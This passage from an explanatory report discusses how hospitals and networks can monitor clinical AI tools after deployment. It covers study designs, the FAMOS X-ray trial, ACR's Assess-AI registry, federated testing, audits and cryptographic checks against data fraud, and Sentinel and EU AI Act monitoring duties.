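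In an invented example with 100 patients for each kind of tumour, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everybody is treated, the model's AUC is 0.60. When patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving radiotherapy, 20 more of them die, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

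So a network cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a system is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that if a model's predicted risks match reality both before and after its introduction, the model is useless for decisions because using it has changed nobody's outcome.

### When the AI influences the right answer

To calculate accuracy, a site needs to know which patients had the illness, and the system can also affect which patients are recorded as having it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture, given antibiotics and recorded signs of organ failure. Suppose an alert makes a doctor order a culture and antibiotics for a borderline patient they would otherwise have watched. If that patient's organs are already failing for another reason, the records will show a case of sepsis that the alert predicted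 correctly. A patient with untreated sepsis and no alert does not count as a missed case.

Extra cases created by the alerts make a system look better than it is, whereas successful treatment makes it look worse. The two errors will cancel out only by luck. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the alerts did not create many extra cases. The sites had already used version 1 for alerts, so the switch was a smaller change for staff than a new alert would have been. But the total could have stayed steady even if the alerts added some cases and treatment prevented others.

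Sites can reduce the problem by asking clinicians who have not seen the AI's output to review a sample of records. For a system that reads scans, a radiologist would read some of them without the AI's marks. Reviewing charts cannot remove the problem completely, because some of the test results in them may exist only because an alert led someone to order the test.

### The hospitals and doctors that use AI are different

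A network can compare patient outcomes at hospitals that do and don't use the system, instead of measuring its accuracy. This is closer to how regulators study drugs, but it brings back confounding. Hospitals that buy a sepsis alert may be richer, or may have just hired a team to improve sepsis care, so their patients could do better than patients at other hospitals even if the alert did nothing.

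Propensity scores and negative controls can help, as they do for drugs, but there may be far fewer decisions to compare. A drug study may include a million separate prescribing decisions. If fifty hospitals each decide once whether to adopt an alert, there are only fifty decisions, however many patients they treat. That is too few to balance the hospitals that adopt the alert and those that don't on hundreds of characteristics.

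Comparing patients within one hospital does not solve the problem, because doctors tend to ignore an alert when the patient looks well. Patients whose alerts they followed will therefore be sicker than those whose alerts they ignored, and the alert could appear to cause deaths. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model may be accurate but doctors may not trust it, or may have no effective treatment to offer. The log would at least record whether staff saw the alerts and responded.

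### Running the system silently

If nobody sees or acts on a system's scores during a silent period before launch, the scores cannot change the diagnosis, treatment or outcome. The silent period therefore gives a reliable measure of accuracy, provided that the patients and workflow resemble those after launch. It cannot show whether the alert helps patients, because nobody has responded to it.

A hospital may be unwilling to silence an alert once doctors depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently at the same time, but the sites relied on them for care. Version 1 ran silently only after version 2 had taken over the alerts. The comparison is useful but not perfectly fair, because version 2 could influence treatment and diagnosis, and therefore its own measured accuracy.

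### Introducing it at different times

Hospitals rarely start using a new system at the same time. Judging by when their data begin, the four sites in the 2026 study started using version 2 in August 2023, October 2023, August 2024 and November 2024. Sites that had not yet switched could have served as a comparison group for those that had, but only for the change from version 1 to version 2, because all four already had an alert. The study did not examine deaths or other effects on patients.

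A method called difference-in-differences uses such gaps. Suppose mortality falls from 12 to 9 per cent at hospitals that adopt an alert, and from 12 to 10 per cent at hospitals that don't. The adopters improved by three percentage points, but two of those probably came from something that affected all the hospitals, such as a mild winter or better treatment. The alert therefore accounts for at most one point.

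This comparison assumes that without the alert the adopters would have improved by the same two points as the others. Analysts can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but not what would have happened to the adopters without the alert. If the adopters also hired more intensive care nurses that year, the AI may not have caused any of the remaining one-point improvement.

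The method suits a distributed network because each site needs to send only its monthly counts of patients and deaths, but it needs many patients. With 5,000 patients in each group both before and after, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the one-point gain runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points. With 20,000, it runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Both intervals would be wider if hospitals' death rates also varied for other reasons.

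The coordinating centre should compare hospitals that have just adopted the alert with hospitals still waiting for it. Earlier adopters make a poor comparison because the alert's effect on them may still be growing or fading. The centre could also randomise the order of adoption so that the keenest or best-staffed hospitals don't all go first. Once every hospital has adopted the alert, there is no comparison group left.

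### Switching it on and off at random

A hospital can go further and decide at random, for each patient or each week, whether staff see the alert. With enough patients or weeks, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except the alert. Each site could keep its own random schedule and return four counts: patients and deaths with the alert on, and patients and deaths with it off.

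This design assumes that the alert has no effect while it is off. But nurses who learned from the alert to check blood pressure sooner may keep doing so in the weeks when it is off, which would make its benefit look smaller. If the hospital randomises individual patients, the same nurses may care for people in both groups. Longer periods or separate wards reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

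Random withholding also gives an unbiased measure of accuracy, and a network can keep the share of patients affected small by combining hospitals' results. Suppose the earlier alert would flag 100 patients at each of fifty hospitals, and each hospital randomly withholds the alert's output for ten of them. With ten cases that the output did not influence, a single hospital's estimate of precision has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With the network's 500 cases, the standard error falls to about two points.

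But on the same figures, about 200 of those 500 patients would deteriorate when the alert could have prevented it. Ansari and colleagues raise this ethical concern about alerts that have become part of normal care. Withholding an alert is much easier to defend before anyone knows whether it helps. Later, a hospital could randomise patients between the old version and the new one, so that everyone still has an alert. That would show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no alert.

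*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a narrower test that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital can repeat the test, since the answer may change over time. A network could use the result to decide whether a site's ordinary accuracy figures can be taken at face value.

### When an update reaches everyone on one day

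A vendor that hosts its own software can update it for every hospital overnight. This removes one source of confounding, since no hospital chose to adopt early. Analysts can compare the weeks before and after the update, and a sudden change at many sites on the same date is strong evidence that the update caused it, if nothing else changed that day. But if the update coincides with the winter flu season or a new national guideline, adding more hospitals will not help separate the effects, because all of them will have experienced both changes.

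A network can look for hospitals that use another vendor's product for comparison, or check whether outcomes the update could not have affected also changed on the same date. It is better if the vendor releases the update in stages, ideally in random order, because the rollout then follows the staggered design.

Hospitals can also keep a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes and run each new version on them before it goes live. Old and new versions are then tested on the same patients, and nobody's treatment depends on the result. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed regular retesting in which hospitals don't see the vendor's code and the vendor doesn't see patients' data. The tests would become less frequent for products whose output stays stable. Testing on stored cases assumes that they still resemble current patients and that the live system receives the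 same inputs as the test did. If an update breaks the connection to the hospital's laboratory, for example, the system will still get good results on the stored cases.

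## What have hospital networks for monitoring AI shown so far?

One of the first tests of a distributed network for monitoring AI took place in two large NHS trusts, and the results appeared in September 2026. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) monitored two commercial products that check chest X-rays for abnormalities. Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, installed it on each trust's own network. The X-rays stayed there, and only summaries went to a shared dashboard.

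### Two X-ray products in two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulation. Staff collected X-rays taken before September 2024 and ran them through the AI products as if they had just arrived, so the results affected no patient's care. FAMOS tracked three things that may change when a product starts to fail: the X-rays going in, the findings coming out, and how often human readers agreed with those findings. The researchers did not check whether the products were right, because hospitals rarely have a prompt and reliable record of who was ill.

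| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays processed | 898 | 564 |
| Inputs | 78 unusual X-rays | Data lost |
| Outputs | Four alarms across the two products | Data lost |
| Readers | Mostly experienced radiographers, in dedicated sessions | Senior trainee radiologists, alongside their normal duties |
| Agreement with the AI over ten sessions | About 70% throughout | Rose from about 70% to just over 80% |

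To check the inputs, an image model from Microsoft turned each X-ray into a long list of numbers. The researchers condensed every list into 27 scores, which kept 88 per cent of the variation between images. They then used a statistic called Hotelling's T² to measure how far each X-ray was from the average one:

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

Each z is one of the scores, in standard deviations above or below its mean. The average T² is about 27, and the researchers treated anything above 53.3 as unusual. Most of the 78 unusual X-rays had an ordinary explanation. In 43 the patient was badly positioned, 16 showed an implant or medical device, and 12 had image artefacts, with some X-rays in more than one group. The researchers reported that 90 per cent had a real quality problem, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85 per cent.

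The method is useful for finding bad images, but the number it flagged, 78, is a poor measure of overall image quality. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same X-rays, so it was bound to flag a little under a tenth of them (78 is 8.7 per cent). A hospital with excellent X-rays would have had about as many flagged. To detect a new scanner, the platform would need to set its threshold on one period's images and apply it to the next period's.

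FAMOS monitored the products' outputs with the risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts described earlier. The charts tracked how often a product reported each finding, because the platform could not measure how often the product was wrong. Each finding had two charts, one to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and one to detect a halving, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. One product began to report more haziness in the lungs and fewer cases of two changes in the aorta. The other began to report more masses in the space between the lungs.

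Nobody knows whether any of these four alarms was real. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. Each chart had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, and about four would raise false alarms by chance.

The charts would also have missed the faulty update imagined at the start, after which a product flags 90 of every 100 tumours instead of 95. That change reduces positive results by about 5 per cent at most, so a chart designed to detect a halving of the odds would almost never signal it. Counting outputs can reveal a badly broken product, but detecting a modest loss of accuracy requires some record of the right answers.

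### Over-reliance or earned trust

Four readers at each site, two for each product, looked at 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. They accepted the AI's output if they agreed with every finding and otherwise rejected it. At site 2, the odds of accepting rose by about 8 per cent with each session (P = 0.02).

This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. The trainees at site 2 were fitting the reviews around clinical work and on-call shifts, which might have made them less careful. But they could equally have learned that the product was usually right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations without knowing which outputs were correct. They also did not grade the X-rays by difficulty, so the later ones may have been easier.

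The rise itself is uncertain. When the researchers charted each reader separately, one at site 2 drifted upwards and another downwards, but none crossed the limits that would indicate a real change. The difference between the two sites' trends is only just statistically significant, and it is based on four people at each site.

Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree and the paper's last author, was less cautious in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, writing that one site had shown higher automation bias, with clinicians accepting AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny". The published data do not support that. A future study could settle the question by including X-rays on which the product is known to be wrong and checking whether readers accept more of its errors as the weeks pass. Suitable X-rays should not be hard to find, because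 every X-ray in the FAMOS study already had a radiologist's report.

### Thirty days

Site 2 has no results for two of the three measures because the platform was set to keep raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted site 2's data after that. As a result, nobody could check whether the four alarms at site 1 also occurred at site 2, although such comparisons are the main reason to have a second site.

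Drug networks seldom face this problem because insurers need their claims for other purposes and keep them for years. Hospitals have no such reason to keep every score an AI product produces, especially the negative ones. The FAMOS researchers recommend longer storage and automatic extraction. A monitoring network should probably go further and keep scores for as long as the relevant outcome takes to appear. If a missed lung tumour takes a year to be discovered, a log kept for only 30 days cannot show that the product missed it.

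The evidence supports the paper's conclusion that this kind of monitoring is feasible, at least technically. The same platform ran inside two trusts, handled products from two vendors and displayed results an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. Shuaib helped to design the study and write it up, so an independent group should repeat it on live patients before hospitals rely on the platform to catch failures.

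### Plans and prototypes

Several larger American projects have announced plans but reported few results. In March 2024, sixteen health organisations and Microsoft formed the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN). According to Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2024), the network would help to develop a "federated national AI outcomes registry" to record how safe and effective AI systems were in real use. Members would not share data or algorithms with each other. The plan sounds much like Sentinel, but for medical AI. The announcement set no date for the registry, which does not seem to have published any findings since.

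Vanderbilt, a founding member of TRAIN, has a working platform called VAMOS that shows staff how the hospital's AI models are performing, including one that predicts readmissions. Staff can set limits for accuracy, drift, fairness and how clinicians respond to alerts, and can pause a model if necessary. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how a team at Vanderbilt designed the platform and what its users needed. Vanderbilt has since made the software open source and formed a collaborative to use it. In an April 2026 talk, Embí listed the University of California, San Francisco, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham among the health systems involved. Healthcare Innovation reported that the members were already meeting and distributing a version of the platform, but the network is still forming. VAMOS currently monitors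 models within one institution, and Embí described continuous comparison between hospitals as something for the future.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, is funding a more ambitious programme called PRECISE-AI, which aims to detect automatically when a clinical AI tool has become less accurate, find the cause and correct it. According to *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, ARPA-H asks each team to work on two clinical uses in the first phase, validating each at three sites, and to add two more uses in the second. Teams had to budget three years for these phases, and the agency was still taking responses to a draft of the call in January 2025, so full results are unlikely before 2028. JD Supra's *ARPA-H Announces New Funding* reports that one part of the programme will aggregate and share data across institutions. That sounds closer to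 pooling data than to a distributed network.

Some large organisations with their own specialists now test their radiology AI regularly, although ARPA-H justifies its *PRECISE-AI* programme by stating that no clinical AI models receive regular testing while in use. The FAMOS paper cites reports from Stanford, the diagnostics company Unilabs and the Mayo Clinic, where staff check their radiology AI daily, weekly and yearly. But ten of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

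In August 2026, twelve US health systems that together treat nearly 20 million patients a year formed a consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). If many members run the same products, the group would be well placed to catch a faulty update, but Aidoc would then be helping to judge its own products. In November, the safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. It was still looking for hospitals to help develop the framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

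### A central registry for radiology AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has been running its registry, Assess-AI, for longer. It opened in November 2024 and collects records in one place instead of sending the analysis to each site. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits details of the scan, the AI's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. The site first removes names and other identifiers but keeps the scan date.

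The registry compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull. ACR calls this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and shows each site its own rate beside the national one. By 2026 the registry covered at least twelve uses of AI, including detecting blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

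With this method, small reading errors can greatly distort the AI's measured accuracy when the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. The AI flags 45 of those 50, or 90 per cent, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If the language model misreads 2 per cent of reports, it will record bleeding in 49 of the 50 real cases and in 19 of the 950 others, or 68 scans in all. The AI flagged about 45 of those 68, so it appears to catch only 66 per cent of cases.

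A constant error rate would distort every month equally, so a site could still learn from the trend. But if ACR switched language models, every site's figures might shift on the same day, as they would after a faulty update from a vendor. ACR could check for this by running old reports through the new model, if it has kept them.

Agreement is also ambiguous, as it was for FAMOS. If radiologists see the AI's result before writing their reports and begin to defer to it, agreement will rise and the registry will show an improvement. To correct for this, ACR would need some scans that radiologists have read without the AI.

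The comparison between sites also has a limit. The registry's national dashboard combines data from all vendors, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*. If one vendor with a tenth of the scans released a bad update that lowered its product's agreement by ten points, the national figure would fall by only one point. ACR collects software versions, so it could run the comparison for each product separately.

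Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the Assess-AI registry, with dozens more signing contracts or connecting. More may join because contributing to the registry is among the criteria for ACR's scheme recognising sites that use AI responsibly. Twenty-two health systems with 965 facilities had joined that scheme. In December 2026, ACR also announced an accreditation programme that will examine how facilities monitor their AI. The programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

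There is no public evidence yet that the registry can catch a failing product. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* how a site might use it to trace a fall in agreement to a scanner upgrade, but the example is hypothetical. All three hold positions at ACR, so they would presumably have used a real case if they had a good one.

### Sending models out for testing

Federated testing has produced more results than monitoring has. In this method, a coordinating centre sends a finished model to several sites, and each site runs it on local records with known answers and returns only the accuracy figures. It uses the same infrastructure as a distributed data network, except that the centre sends the model along with the analysis.

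MedPerf, an open platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, organises such tests for medical AI. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues described it in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023). Each site downloads one piece of software that puts its data into the expected form, one that contains the model, and one that scores the model's output. The site runs them behind its own firewall and approves the scores before they leave the site.

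The largest demonstration was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, which tested 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The models outlined brain tumours on MRI scans and were scored against outlines that experts had approved. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report that the models did well on average but failed on particular kinds of data at some institutions. A test on scans from a few hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

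OHDSI has done the same with models that predict illness from health records. Reps and colleagues (2020) took five published scores for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, rewrote them for the OMOP data model and tested them on women in nine databases from three countries. Once the scores were rewritten, the study took 60 days. Only six databases had enough data, and the scores' average AUCs across those six ranged from 0.57 to 0.63, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

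These studies are good evidence that institutions will run someone else's model on their own patients' data and return honest scores, including poor ones. But they are one-off tests on stored data, so they can't show whether a product has recently got worse or what doctors did with its output. A network could repeat such a test after each update, but someone would have to keep supplying fresh cases with known answers. Producing those answers takes expert time, as with outlining brain tumours, so for many products it would be the main expense.

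### Choosing between a registry, local monitoring and a network

For imaging AI in the United States, a central registry is currently the more practical option. ACR's registry, Assess-AI, does not need ethics board approval because it counts as quality improvement. A site pays between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on its number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 if it is new to ACR's registries. Assess-AI does not need a programmer for each study or the rounds of approval that slowed Canada's CNODES pilot. Because the data are pooled, ACR can change a definition and start again. A hospital can also delete its own copy of the records after 30 days without affecting the comparison, provided the records have already reached the registry.

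However, the reports have to leave the hospital. Each site is responsible for removing identifiers from free text, where a patient's name or unusual job can appear in any sentence. Some hospitals will refuse to take part, and others may have no legal way to do so. If those that refuse have different patients or products from those that join, the national benchmark will not describe them. A registry also contains only what its members send. An image report records what the radiologist thought that day, which is a reasonable standard for bleeding in the skull but a poor one for an early tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

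Local monitoring lets the people who see a problem act on it. Staff can open the scan, check the patient's full record, ask the doctor what happened and switch the product off the same afternoon. But many hospitals lack the specialists and equipment this work needs, and the FAMOS paper names both shortages among the reasons why monitoring remains patchy. Chow and colleagues suggest that regional networks could support smaller hospitals. Small numbers are also a problem, even at large hospitals.

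A network still needs local monitoring, because each site has to log the AI's output, keep the log and investigate when something looks wrong. ACR's registry also depends on it. When the AI and a report disagree, the registry alerts the site, where a reviewer can re-identify the patient and look at the scan. According to Coombs and colleagues, ACR's software already runs inside each hospital and can process data there. ACR could therefore move towards a distributed design by having that software read the reports locally and return only counts. ACR could then no longer reread old reports centrally, and each hospital would need a computer able to run the language model.

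The distributed design seems most worth the extra effort when the evidence of whether the AI was right appears later, in another part of the patient's record. If an AI product clears a chest X-ray and the patient is diagnosed with lung cancer ten months later, the evidence of a possible miss is in a pathology result, which Assess-AI does not collect. The hospital can link the two records itself and report two numbers: how many patients with lung cancer had an earlier X-ray that the product read, and how many of those X-rays it had cleared. Some of the cleared X-rays will have shown no visible sign of cancer, so a radiologist who doesn't know the outcome would need to reread a sample. None of the projects described here has yet reported such counts from several hospitals.

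## Can outsiders trust results from data they cannot inspect?

In May 2020, The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The World Health Organization paused trials of hydroxychloroquine because of the findings, according to *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*, a commentary from SPS, an NHS pharmacy service. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

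Clinicians and statisticians soon asked how Surgisphere, a tiny company, could have collected so many records from hundreds of hospitals, as MyJoyOnline recounts. The Guardian noticed that the paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere attributed the discrepancy to a hospital it had assigned to the wrong continent. But seven Australian hospitals supposedly in the database told the newspaper they had never heard of the company, according to The Week's *Influential hydroxychloroquine data came from a small U.S. company*.

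The other three authors then commissioned an independent review, with Desai's consent. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) report in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper two weeks after it appeared.

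An honest distributed data network would also refuse to hand over its patients' records, for much the same reasons that Surgisphere gave, so outsiders need another way to tell the two apart.

### Why a real network is harder to invent

Surgisphere both supplied and analysed the data, so nobody else could contradict it. In a distributed network, the records belong to hospitals or insurers whose own staff run the program. To invent 671 sites, a coordinating centre would also have to invent the staff at each one, and a journal editor could expose the fraud by phoning a few hospitals and asking whether they had run the program and what count they had returned.

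Sentinel's partners take part under contract. According to *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024), anyone can download the network's common data model, its programs for checking data quality and running queries, and the specifications and reports of past studies. A sceptical statistician can therefore see exactly how Sentinel defined a case and run the same code on another database.

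Running it on Sentinel's own data is harder because the Sentinel Initiative limits access to the FDA, contracted partners and outsiders who go through IMEDS. IMEDS lets companies, universities and non-profit organisations query the network. The FDA has unlimited rights to the data that the Operations Center holds, but these are mostly totals, so even the regulator normally relies on the partners to report accurately what is in patients' records.

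### Matching the check to the fault

A network's result can be wrong even if every hospital in it is real, and a check that catches one kind of fault may miss another.

| What can go wrong | Example | Checks most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error at a site | Somebody has mapped a laboratory code to the wrong test | Quality reports, planted test cases, published code |
| Selective participation | Hospitals with poor results stay out | Protocol and list of sites published in advance |
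| A site or vendor with an interest in the answer | A vendor helps to decide what counts as a miss | Independent coordinating centre, published protocol |
| Fabricated inputs | A site deletes missed tumours from its log | On-site audit of sampled records |

Selective participation can make results misleading even when every site is honest. Suppose an AI system misses 5 per cent of tumours at thirty hospitals and 10 per cent at twenty others of the same size. If only the thirty join, the network will report 5 per cent, although the true figure for all fifty is 7 per cent. Auditing the members would find nothing wrong. The network can at least publish which hospitals it invited, which joined and which later withdrew. It can also forbid sites to leave a study after seeing their own results.

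A published protocol stops people who want a particular answer from changing the definition of a miss once the results are in. It also helps if the coordinating centre has no stake in the product. By contrast, the platform vendor's chief executive helped design FAMOS. The Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel System Principles and Policies* (2019) provides for a conflict of interest committee, requires disclosure and sets penalties for breaking the rules.

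The coordinating centre can also make mistakes. If it shows every site all the totals it received, any site can check its own total and redo the addition. Secure aggregation prevents these checks because it hides each site's total from everyone else.

The centre can use planted test cases to check the calculation at each site. It might send every hospital 200 invented patients, including 13 whose tumours the AI missed. If a hospital's program returns 11, something in the local set-up is wrong, perhaps the way it reads dates. A dishonest site could recognise the test file and process it correctly while falsifying its real data. To make this harder, an auditor can slip the invented patients into the site's working copy of the records and check whether the total rises by 13. But neither test can show whether the real patients' records are accurate.

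### Reading a sample of the charts

A hospital's own staff can check its entries against patients' charts, but outsiders need an independent auditor to do it. The auditor can work on the hospital's premises and take away only the number of errors. Surgisphere would have failed such an audit at once, because the Australian hospitals had supplied it with no records to show an auditor.

The auditor doesn't need to read everything. If a share f of a large set of records is false, a random sample of n records will include at least one of them with probability

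1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records are false, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. This is true whether the hospital has 20,000 records or two million.

A site that wants to hide a failure, however, needs to falsify very few records. Suppose a hospital has used its AI system on 10,000 scans, 200 of them from patients with cancer. If it has changed ten misses to catches, only one record in a thousand is false, and an auditor choosing scans at random would have to check about 2,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. An auditor choosing from the pathology laboratory's list of the 200 cancer patients would have to check only about 50 for the same chance. The list should come from people who don't manage the AI system, because a site that edits both the log and the list could still hide its misses.

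### Proving which program ran

Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of this trust. A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor mentioned earlier, can also prove which program it ran, through a process called attestation:

1. The network publishes its program along with the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The site loads the program and its records into the protected area, and the processor calculates the program's hash for itself.
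3. The processor signs the hash and the result with a secret key that only genuine chips of that make have.
4. The coordinating centre checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.

If everything matches, the site ran the agreed program and did not edit the result afterwards. But the centre has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the site has physical control of the machine. In 2018, researchers extracted signing keys of this kind from Intel processors. Kotevska and colleagues recommend trusted execution for the most sensitive settings, as one layer among several.

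A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site first commits to its records, which is like sealing each one in an envelope whose contents it cannot later swap. One common method, the Pedersen commitment, seals a number x as

C = gˣhʳ mod p

where g, h and p are public numbers, r is a random number that the site keeps secret, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, and let x be 1 if the AI missed a patient's tumour and 0 if it did not:

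| Patient | x | r | Sealed value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | |

The site publishes the sealed values, then later reports two misses and reveals that its secret numbers add up to 10. Anyone can multiply the sealed values to get 8 × 13 × 18 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The claimed totals give 2² × 3¹⁰ = 236,196, which also leaves 9, so they are consistent with the sealed records. If the site had claimed only one miss, the remainder would have been 16. With numbers this small, a dishonest site could find a different total for the secret numbers that fits a false claim, but real systems use numbers so large that no computer could find one in practice.

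The site could still cheat by adding an invented patient with x = −1, which would cancel a miss. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that every sealed value is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. Similar proofs can verify a whole regression, but producing one takes far more computing than running the regression.

Both techniques can show which program ran on which committed data, but not whether the data were true or complete. Surgisphere could have made up 96,000 patients, committed to them, run a correct program and produced a valid proof. A hospital that deleted ten misses from its log before committing to it would also pass.

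Commitments would be more useful combined with audits. If a hospital seals its log every night, it cannot rewrite last month's entries when it hears that an auditor is coming. For a new network, though, honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than fraud, so quality reports and chart reviews seem a better first use of its money than cryptography.

Sites also worry about whether someone else's program is safe to run on their records. Reviewing the code separately at every site duplicates work, while a single central reviewer becomes a bottleneck that everyone has to trust. Kotevska and colleagues favour having several reviewers sign each program and letting each site decide whose signatures to accept.

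### Who can make institutions take part?

An audit is possible only if an institution joins the network and lets the auditor in. The 2007 law behind Sentinel requires the FDA to build the system but does not require any insurer to join. The FDA gets its data through contracts, so the law matters mainly because it gives the agency a lasting reason to pay for them.

Voluntary hospital networks for AI, such as TRAIN, have no comparable mandate or budget. A hospital that fears embarrassing results can simply stay out.

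Even willing institutions may take a long time to join. Kotevska and colleagues, drawing on federated learning projects in laboratories, health research and business, report that agreements and approvals often take longest in regulated fields. They also report that data users and data custodians have different incentives, and that sharing depends more on personal relationships than on official policy. A network of hospitals would probably meet the same obstacles, because it needs approval from the same lawyers and data custodians.

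### What Sentinel costs, and where it is going

Sentinel has a legal mandate, but it is now running on a temporary contract. On 26 March 2026 the FDA awarded Harvard Pilgrim Health Care up to $31,654,145 to keep the system going, according to the award notice, *Sentinel System Bridge Contract*. That is about $21 million a year if the agency uses all 18 months. The FDA needed to prevent a lapse in service until it could award a competitive contract for the next version, Sentinel 3.0, according to its *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026). The money covers the main analysis system, the newer network of linked claims and health records, and management and security.

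A regulator cannot easily replace an organisation that has run a network for years, which gives a funder less leverage if it ever doubts the coordinating centre's work. Sentinel's main contract attracted seven bids in 2019, and the FDA later raised its ceiling from $220 million to $310 million, according to HigherGov. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 75F40126C00029* (2026) lists one bidder for a stopgap Sentinel contract, with an initial commitment of $10.5 million. The FDA can extend that contract twice, to 28 September 2027 at the latest. The agency planned a similar stopgap in 2026 for BEST, its network for vaccines and other biological products. In *Intent to sole source for BEST 1 Bridge Contract to Acumen LLC*, the FDA argues that moving the work to a new contractor would cause delays.

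Drug companies pay for part of Sentinel through their FDA fees. In fee negotiations in late 2025, the FDA asked only for enough to maintain the system. The companies replied that fees were meant to supplement federal budget money, not replace it, according to the FDA's minutes. They also asked for more access to Sentinel's data and for clearer explanations of when the FDA considers the system good enough to answer a question. The current fee law and the last extension of the bridge contract both end in September 2027. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would support Sentinel 3.0, but Congress has to pass a new law first (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

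Sentinel 3.0 would largely abandon the distributed design. The FDA told the companies in November 2025 that it would move all the data to one central platform, where its own staff could analyse them directly with less outside help. In its *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), the FDA was considering a single "data broker" that would buy or license records from many sources, remove identifiers and deliver the data to a government-owned platform.

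This would let the FDA's staff inspect the data, although the public still could not. Somebody would still have to check that the broker's records were genuine and complete, since Surgisphere also offered records it said it had gathered from others. American companies already sell insurance claims, but few hospitals keep the logs that would show what an AI system told a doctor, so a network for monitoring AI probably couldn't copy the new design soon.

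### Monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act

European law will require companies and hospitals to do some of the monitoring themselves. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement from the European Society of Radiology, give hospitals and radiology practices as examples of deployers. Three articles of the Act matter most for monitoring high-risk systems, a category that includes most AI medical devices:

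| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody may have died as a result |

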